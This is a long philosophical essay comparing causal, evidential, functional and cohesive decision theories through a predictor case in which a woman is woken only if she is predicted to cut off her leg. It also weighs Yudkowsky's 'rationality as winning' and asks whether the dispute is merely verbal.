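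Defenders of CDT and EDT don't regard the wish to bind oneself as a defect. Schwarz calls it "standard lore" that it would sometimes be better to be irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that each side can point to an event that justifies the change in advice. CDT's advice changes when the agent can no longer affect the prediction, and EDT's changes when she learns what the prediction was. They add that a follower of EDT would be hypocritical to criticize CDT for the change. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy, who ranks EDT above FDT and FDT above CDT, thinks it wishful to assume that the true theory of rationality must give steady advice.

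Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave a more general defence in 2004, using a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, over two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. No single piece changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so she accepts each one and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly all the apple and stay in Eden. They conclude that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this isn't a fault in their decision theory.

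Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle. On this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only when agents can't bind themselves. He rejects it because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. The fact that she would have done well in that problem doesn't justify the advice she gets when she can't bind herself.

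He compares this to a case in which Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and is waiting for him there. A coin that Death couldn't predict would give the man an even chance of surviving, but that doesn't settle what he should do without one. The excuse would be reasonable if every theory did equally badly without binding, but cohesive decision theory does better.

Even if Meacham is right that it counts against CDT and EDT that their followers stay asleep, it doesn't follow that the woman should cut off her leg. When asked why an agent should care what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities, Meacham answered that we are justified in accepting a cohesive theory to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. He admits that some of its advice isn't. For example, it recommends that an alcoholic go to her favourite bar, because the best strategy is to go and not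 drink, even though she expects that she will drink. By this standard, advising someone to cut off her leg for no benefit must count seriously against the theory, and we have to weigh that against the theory's advantages.

### Taking money from followers of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer present a stronger argument against CDT, in which its followers lose money they could have kept by walking away. In their first case, **Adversarial Offer**, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

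Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if she was wrong. His expected result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. CDT doesn't let him use his own choice as evidence about the boxes, so he goes by what he believed beforehand. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box and the second box. These add up to 1. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Together, these come to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. By his reckoning, that box is worth at least

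0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and he buys. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that he has probably bought an empty box.

The second case turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that if the sale goes ahead, he will buy a box and can expect to lose $0.25, so CDT recommends paying her to cancel. He then loses $0.20 for certain, though he could have lost nothing by refusing every offer. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

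The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability 0.5 + *e*, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*e*) in the boxes, and CDT will still recommend a purchase that loses money on average. A defender of CDT might doubt that anyone could predict the buyer this well, but can hardly do so while accepting a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time about a choice thirty years away.

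Another defence appeals to risk aversion. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon considers a case similar to Adversarial Offer that also includes a safe option, and argues that an agent who dislikes risk may prefer that option without giving up CDT. This defence doesn't directly answer Oesterheld and Conitzer, because they stipulate that their buyer is indifferent to risk.

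One possible repair, *policy-CDT*, tells the buyer to do on Tuesday whatever he would have committed himself to on Monday. Buying nothing is a better policy than paying to opt out, so he keeps his $0.20. But he would still buy a box in the single-stage version, because he has no earlier chance to choose a policy.

That dependence on earlier decisions has strange results. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor observes her, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. On one reading of policy-CDT, she should take one box on Saturday because she had a decision to make on Thursday. If she had no decision to make on Thursday, she should take both. On the same reading, the woman in the leg-removal case would have to remove her leg if her story begins with a trivial choice at bedtime, but keep it if the story begins when she wakes.

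### Whether the lost money bears on the leg

Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. Even if they are right, the counterexample doesn't support cutting off the leg. EDT recommends buying nothing, refusing to pay on Monday, and keeping the leg. Someone who gives up CDT because of these bets can therefore adopt EDT and still think she should keep her leg.

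The leg-removal case also lacks the features that make the bets so damaging. The buyer pays on Monday even though nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify his change of view, whereas the woman's simulation and her waking come between her plan and her act. And when she keeps her leg, she gets the best outcome available, so nobody is taking anything from her.

The price of the machine is the closest equivalent to the buyer's $0.20. If it costs 1 unit, payable before she falls asleep, a follower of CDT or EDT can expect 58.94, while someone who ranks policies doesn't need the machine and can expect 59.94. The follower of CDT or EDT loses that unit because she can't trust herself to carry out a plan. But Oesterheld and Conitzer say that most decision theorists don't find the willingness to pay for a commitment a compelling objection to CDT, and EDT can be defended in the same way.

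Following EDT can also lose you money. Meacham discusses a case from Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whichever it predicts, the Red Sox bet gives a result $1 better, so EDT recommends it every time. On average, you win once, lose nine times and end up $7 down, while followers of CDT ignore the predictor, bet on the Yankees and end up $7 ahead.

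This is closer to leg removal, because the agent learns something that depends on her own choice and then treats it as settled. A follower of EDT would commit to choosing the Yankees before hearing from the predictor, and cohesive EDT recommends the Yankees without any prior commitment. So a defender of ranking policies can say that her theory avoids one loss that CDT suffers and another that EDT suffers.

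But a theory doesn't have to recommend cutting to avoid both losses. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a version of CDT for an agent who has several sets of probabilities for the boxes and judges each option by the set least favourable to it. Each box is probably empty on at least one set, so she buys neither and has no reason to pay on Monday. The odds on the baseball games are known, so she should bet on the Yankees, as other followers of CDT do. When she wakes, she is certain what each act will bring, so she keeps her leg. She would still have bought the machine the night before.

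## Whether rewarded irrationality shows a limit of rationality

A theory that avoids both losses and recommends keeping the leg still leaves nearly all its followers asleep. If such a theory is right about how to choose, people who would choose well get almost nothing, while people who would choose badly get thirty good years and a decent life afterwards. Critics of FDT can conclude from the case that FDT has misdescribed rationality, and also that rationality has limits as an ideal.

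### Two arguments from the same facts

The argument against FDT has three premises:

1. When the woman chooses, she knows that cutting off her leg will harm her and do no good for anything she cares about.
2. It is irrational to do something if you know that about it.
3. FDT implies that cutting off her leg is rational.
4. Therefore, FDT is mistaken about rationality.

The argument for a limit begins in the same way:

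1. When the woman chooses, she knows that cutting off her leg will harm her and do no good for anything she cares about.
2. It is irrational to do something if you know that about it.
3. The predictor wakes nearly everyone who will cut and almost nobody who won't, so people who would choose irrationally fare much better than people who would choose rationally.
4. If people fare worse because they would choose rationally, rationality has a limit as an ideal.
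5. Therefore, rationality has a limit as an ideal.

The two arguments share their first two premises, so anyone who accepts that the case shows a limit has already accepted most of the argument against FDT. Omnizoid accepts both arguments. But the argument for a limit doesn't count against CDT or EDT, because if those theories are right about the leg, we should expect their followers to stay asleep.

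Neither argument works against someone who rejects the premise about what the woman knows. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post, rejects that premise in Bomb by comparing the case to one with two identical white rooms. A man wakes in one of the rooms after a coin toss he can't remember. A box in front of him holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, and there is no point in asking whether he should take it if the coin landed tails, because he can't tell how it landed. The post treats the agent looking at the bomb as equally ignorant, since she might be the simulation. This is the simulation reply again, and it doesn't help if the predictor works without simulating anyone.

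A follower of FDT who grants what the woman knows has to deny that cutting is irrational. To see why, consider three claims that can't all be true:

- Cutting off the leg is irrational.
- People who will cut off their leg predictably fare better than people who won't, because of how they will choose.
- People never predictably fare worse because they would choose rationally.

Cutters are guaranteed to fare better in this case, so Omnizoid gives up the claim that rational choosers never fare worse, and Heighn gives up the claim that cutting is irrational. Neither can refute the other by citing the sleepers, since both can explain why they are asleep. They need to ask which is more certain, that it is irrational to injure yourself for nothing or that choosing rationally never predictably leaves you worse off.

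One might also doubt that faring worse amounts to a limit. Honesty often costs people money, but making money isn't the point of honesty. Rationality, as decision theorists understand it, is more closely connected with getting what you want, so it is stranger when being rational gets you less of it. Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. He doesn't think this refutes the theory, because the theory may itself imply that they should acquire a different disposition. That advice helps a sleeper only if they have been warned.

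### Three claims about limits

People who talk about the limits of rationality may mean any of three things, and the leg-removal case supports them to different degrees.

The mildest claim is that **rational people sometimes fare worse**. Schwarz treats it as standard, and Gibbard, Harper and Lewis relied on it when they answered the taunt about being rich. The clearest example in omnizoid's second reply to Heighn is a demon who tortures only very rational people. Such people will suffer whatever the right account of rationality is. Yudkowsky accepts something similar about predictors who reward a gene or a particular way of reasoning, but he denies that rational people fare worse when the predictor looks only at what they choose, as the leg predictor does.

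A reader of Schwarz's post suggested that people in these cases benefit from being *considered* irrational, which is compatible with being perfectly rational. Schwarz agreed, but thought that in Newcomb's problem it would also be better to have been irrational all along, because the predictor would then very likely have filled the box. Both points apply to the leg. A keeper does best if the predictor mistakes her for a cutter, but it rarely makes that mistake, so a sleeper who wants it to expect cutting would do better to be a cutter.

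A different claim is that **it can be rational to make yourself irrational**. Parfit holds this, using Schelling's robber as his example, and so do the many followers of CDT who would train themselves, before the predictor looks at them, to take one box. It doesn't follow that rationality fails to benefit people. The man facing the robber does well because he is rational enough to take the drug that makes him irrational. A sleeper who has a warning can likewise train herself to be a cutter, but without a warning she never has the chance.

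The boldest claim is that **a choice can be the rational one and still not be what you should do**. In the leg case, this would mean that keeping the leg is rational but the woman should cut it off anyway. Nobody in this debate seems to defend that. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* comes closest. It describes an imagined hitchhiker who finds paying obviously irrational but can't bring himself to walk away, and an imagined victim of Bomb who burns because she has to "act correctly". But the author prefers another framing and thinks this one ultimately fails, because nobody who tries to justify the choice can avoid metaphysics. The essay's only claim about what anyone ought to do is that you should make the general commitment as soon as possible.

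So this option understandably has no defenders. When the rational choice differs from what someone should do, it is usually because she doesn't know something. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. It may be rational for him to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he shouldn't. The woman with the saw has made no such mistake. Defending the option would require a reason for cutting that decision theory leaves out, such as loyalty to a past self or gratitude to the predictor. But in the original sleep version, her past self asked nothing of her, and the predictor gains nothing from the leg.

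### Rationality as winning

Yudkowsky gives the strongest case against the view that rewarded irrationality shows a limit of rationality. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he wrote that "Rational agents should WIN", where winning means getting whatever you care about, including other people's happiness. He looks at who leaves with the most money, asks what way of choosing got them there, and calls that way rational, rather than starting from an idea of reasonable choice. He would give up standard decision theory if a rival did systematically better because of the choices it led to.

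Yudkowsky's test is therefore that a rational person never envies someone else's *mere choice*. You can envy a person's genes if a predictor rewards genes. But he thinks Rachel, Joyce's follower of CDT, really envies Irene's choice to leave the smaller sum, and he advises doing the act you envy.

The envy test gives an odd result in the leg case. Among the women who are awake, cutters end up with 60 and keepers with 100, so a cutter who meets a keeper will envy her choice. If the cutter acts on that envy, she keeps her leg. The people with reason to envy the cutters are the keepers who are still asleep, and they cannot cut. A defender of cutting can reply that the comparison should include the sleepers, because a cutter who had been going to keep her leg would almost certainly never have woken. But FDT already compares the options that way, so the envy test gives the defender no independent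 support.

Yudkowsky also asks whether you would spend an extra hour thinking about Newcomb's problem if you were confident that it would convince you to take one box. He finds it odd to want such an argument and still call the choice irrational, since we normally think to find out which choice is best. Before she falls asleep, the woman would gladly spend an hour acquiring a lasting belief that she should cut, but once she is holding the saw, she would do better to avoid the argument.

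He then gives a case with higher stakes, in which your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. A transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and an opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. Most parents would surely be tempted to take only the opaque box, whatever they thought of the theory. But EDT also recommends taking only that box. To make the case more like leg removal, suppose the predictor cured your daughter thirty years ago because it expected you to cut off your leg today. A bigger prize would make you more grateful, but it wouldn't tempt you to cut off your leg, because she will stay cured either way. The temptation in the serum case depends on not yet knowing whether the opaque box holds the better serum.

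This view can condemn leg removal for losing, but not for being pointless. In *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009), Yudkowsky says you should reconsider what is rational if the "irrational" agent outcompetes you on "a systematic and predictable basis". Keepers wake only when the predictor makes a rare error, so the cutters are the systematic winners. With the utilities used so far, cutting stops winning only if the predictor is less than 62.5% accurate or relies on something the woman's choice makes no difference to, such as a gene. Given a good enough predictor, cutting off both legs would also win, as would any other injury that left a life worth waking up for.

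Critics will think this refutes the view. A defender could answer that people formed their sense of what is reasonable in a world without such predictors, so they shouldn't trust it here. That is a fair point about unusual cases in general, but the judgement that you shouldn't injure yourself for nothing is about as secure as any judgement we use to test theories of choice.

It is also unclear how much we learn by calling the winning choice rational. If "rational" just means "systematically winning", then calling the cutters rational adds nothing to the fact that they do better, which omnizoid accepts. A commenter on the 2009 post shows another problem with this definition by imagining a predictor who promises you a million dollars if and only if you are irrational. If being rational means making the choice that wins, the predictor can't keep this promise, because anyone who gets the million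 has won, so they are rational and shouldn't have got it.

Another commenter there prefers a weaker slogan, that whatever systematically loses is not rationality, and makes an exception for anyone who purely rewards irrationality. It isn't obvious whether the exception covers the leg predictor, whose reward depends only on whether a woman will cut, not on how she reasons. But if nobody could have a good reason for such a pointless act, the predictor rewards only irrational people in practice.

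*Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, a later LessWrong post, calls the slogan "a bit of a trap". The slogan was a response to people who cared about rituals of logic even when these got in the way of their goals. That complaint is sensible about some people, but it doesn't apply to a woman who is awake and keeps her leg, since she isn't sacrificing any of her goals.

Yudkowsky has since put the point more cautiously. In remarks from December 2023 that a commenter quotes under the 2009 post, he says he should have called winning a sanity check on how rational you can claim to have been. He thinks anyone who says that the winning strategy isn't the most rational one should check both their reasoning and what they mean by their words. Omnizoid could check both and still say that cutters win and that cutting is irrational.

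### Whether we have reason to be rational

Omnizoid and Heighn both assume that it matters to the woman whether cutting is rational. Philosophers have also asked whether anyone has a reason to be rational. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), John Broome distinguishes what rationality requires from what we have reason to do. A legal code can require something of you without giving you any real reason to do it, and in principle the same could be true of rationality. Broome believes that we have reason to be rational, but admits that he can't prove it. Niko Kolodny argues against this view in "Why Be Rational?" (2005).

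Kolodny is discussing coherence among a person's attitudes, which is only part of what decision theorists mean by rationality. If you believe you ought to see a doctor but don't intend to, you are being irrational, whether or not you need one. He points out that if the requirement to be coherent gave you a reason to go, you could create a reason for doing something just by believing that you ought to do it. He thinks people feel bound by such requirements because they already believe they have reasons for the act itself.

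On Kolodny's view, the woman's reason to keep her leg is that she will want to walk on it, and the fact that keeping it would also be rational gives her no further reason. The limit of rationality then looks less troubling. We may usually do better by being coherent, but a predictor can reward a particular incoherence without weakening the reasons she already had.

If rationality is coherence, the claim also has a version that nobody in the debate defends. A convinced follower of FDT believes that she ought to cut off her leg. By Broome's standard, she is irrational if she keeps this belief and doesn't intend to cut, though she can also restore coherence by giving up the belief. As long as she holds it, cutting is the coherent thing to do, but a critic can add that she still shouldn't do it. Cutting would then be rational in this limited sense without being what she should do.

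Omnizoid comes close to saying this. When readers objected to the word "crazy", he replied that he was calling the view crazy, not the people, and that smart people can believe crazy things. He didn't say it would therefore be rational for them to cut.

### Rewards of the wrong kind

Suppose a demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire him. Philosophers say that this threat is *the wrong kind of reason* for admiration, because it makes admiring the demon useful without making him admirable. Kavka's offer of a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin is similar. If the leg predictor's reward belonged with these cases, critics could neatly explain why it doesn't make cutting rational.

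But cutting is an act, and a reward can be a good reason for an act. If someone offers you $1,000 to stand on one leg for a minute, you have a reason to do so. The predictor forecasts what the woman will do, not what she admires or what she intends at bedtime. She can also cut off her leg *because* the predictor wakes cutters, as a follower of FDT would. It is much harder to admire someone because he has threatened you, or to intend to drink a toxin you expect to have no reason to drink.

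The comparison also fails because having the attitude will bring you something in the demon and billionaire cases, while cutting will bring the woman nothing by the time she picks up the saw. The demon will still hurt you if you don't admire him, and the billionaire hasn't yet paid you when you try to form the intention. For a follower of CDT, the fact that she woke is therefore no reason at all to cut. For a follower of FDT, it is the right kind of reason, because her waking depends on the same procedure as the act, so neither needs the idea of a wrong kind of reason for the act.

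It does apply to believing FDT. A woman with a warning has an excellent reason to make herself believe FDT, but the reward is no more evidence for FDT than the demon's reward was for Parfit's theory about pink bow ties. Someone who argues for FDT only from the benefits of believing it overlooks this. Heighn avoids this mistake by claiming that the waking counts in favour of the act itself.

Yudkowsky could reply that theories of choice are a special case. If a theory of choice is correct because following it brings rewards, then those rewards are evidence for it. He would have to exclude the case of a demon who rewards people for believing CDT, which he can do by counting only rewards for choices. But the rewards then support FDT only if his account of rationality as winning is right.

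### Whether the dispute is verbal

Many readers suspect that the two sides are arguing about a word. One commenter on omnizoid's first reply tells him to stop using "rational" and asks what real-world effects he wants to achieve. The commenter argues that if FDT makes them better off on average and CDT lets them write in their diary about how rational they are, FDT clearly wins. Under the second reply, another reader asks omnizoid to explain the debate to a foreigner who has never heard the word. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted in the essay on commitment theory, thinks much of academics' lack of interest in these theories comes from a semantic disagreement about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean.

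Part of the argument depends on definitions. Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theories are about which decisions are wise and sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy accused him of defining his way to victory. The definition alone couldn't show that cutting is unwise, but he also expects readers to find the cutting crazy when they imagine being there.

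David Chalmers describes a way to test for verbal disputes in a 2011 article on the subject. Ban the suspect word and see whether the two sides can still find something to disagree about. Without the word "rational", omnizoid and Heighn can agree on a good deal:

- The predictor wakes 999 out of 1,000 cutters and one out of 1,000 keepers.
- Before falling asleep, a person would be better off being a cutter.
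- Someone building an agent to face this predictor would do well to build a cutter.
- Once the woman is awake, cutting off her leg will cause nothing good.

They still disagree about what to do with the saw. Heighn would cut, and omnizoid would put it down. They would also advise a friend differently, even if she cared only about how her own life went. The foreigner could understand this disagreement without learning any new words.

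Gibbard's later book on ethics, *Thinking How to Live* (2003), offers an answer to the objection that "what to do" is just another way of saying "rational." He argues that people who disagree about what to do disagree in their plans. Heighn plans to cut if the situation arises and omnizoid plans not to, and agreeing on the meanings of words would not make their plans the same.

Asking about real-world effects doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on when someone asks. The commenter who mentioned the diary was thinking about averages, which already include the benefit of waking up, but a woman who asks what she can still accomplish will get omnizoid's answer.

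FDT and CDT usually lead to the same choice in everyday life, which may be why the dispute can look verbal. A commenter on the first reply recommends FDT for habits such as exercise. The commenter argues that if you skip exercise today because you don't feel like it, you will probably skip it tomorrow too, so the question is whether you want to be a person who skips. The commenter concedes that CDT can also recommend exercising, because skipping today helps cause you to skip tomorrow. In the leg-removal case, the choice has no such effect on the future, and the two theories give different advice.

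If Christiano is right, this also affects how much weight to give the experts. Bentham's Bulldog says that no academic decision theorists accept FDT, and thinks this should make its defenders doubt themselves. Commenters reply that the field is too small for its consensus to mean much, or that many leading philosophers now work in industry and accept some version of the theory, though the commenter who says this names none of them. But if academics mean something different by "rational", their rejection of FDT is partly evidence about how they use the word. It counts against cutting only if they would also refuse to cut, as presumably nearly all of them would.

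Omnizoid and Heighn also disagree about what the woman should suppose when she considers keeping her leg. On one reading, we hold the past fixed, so she is awake and has both legs. On the other, called *backtracking*, we also change whatever would have had to be different earlier, so the predictor foresaw that she would keep her leg and left her asleep.

Schwarz raised this issue about the transparent Newcomb problem in his referee's report. If you can see that the box for the large prize is empty, it is natural in English to say that you would get nothing if you took only that box. He accepts that a backtracking reading can become available when the predictor is very reliable, a point he credits to the philosopher Terry Horgan. But he denies that we can find out what an English sentence means by seeing which agents get rich, and he advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about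 such sentences. They could do so without giving up FDT. Both sides would then accept that the sentence about the woman has two readings but still disagree about which one she should act on.
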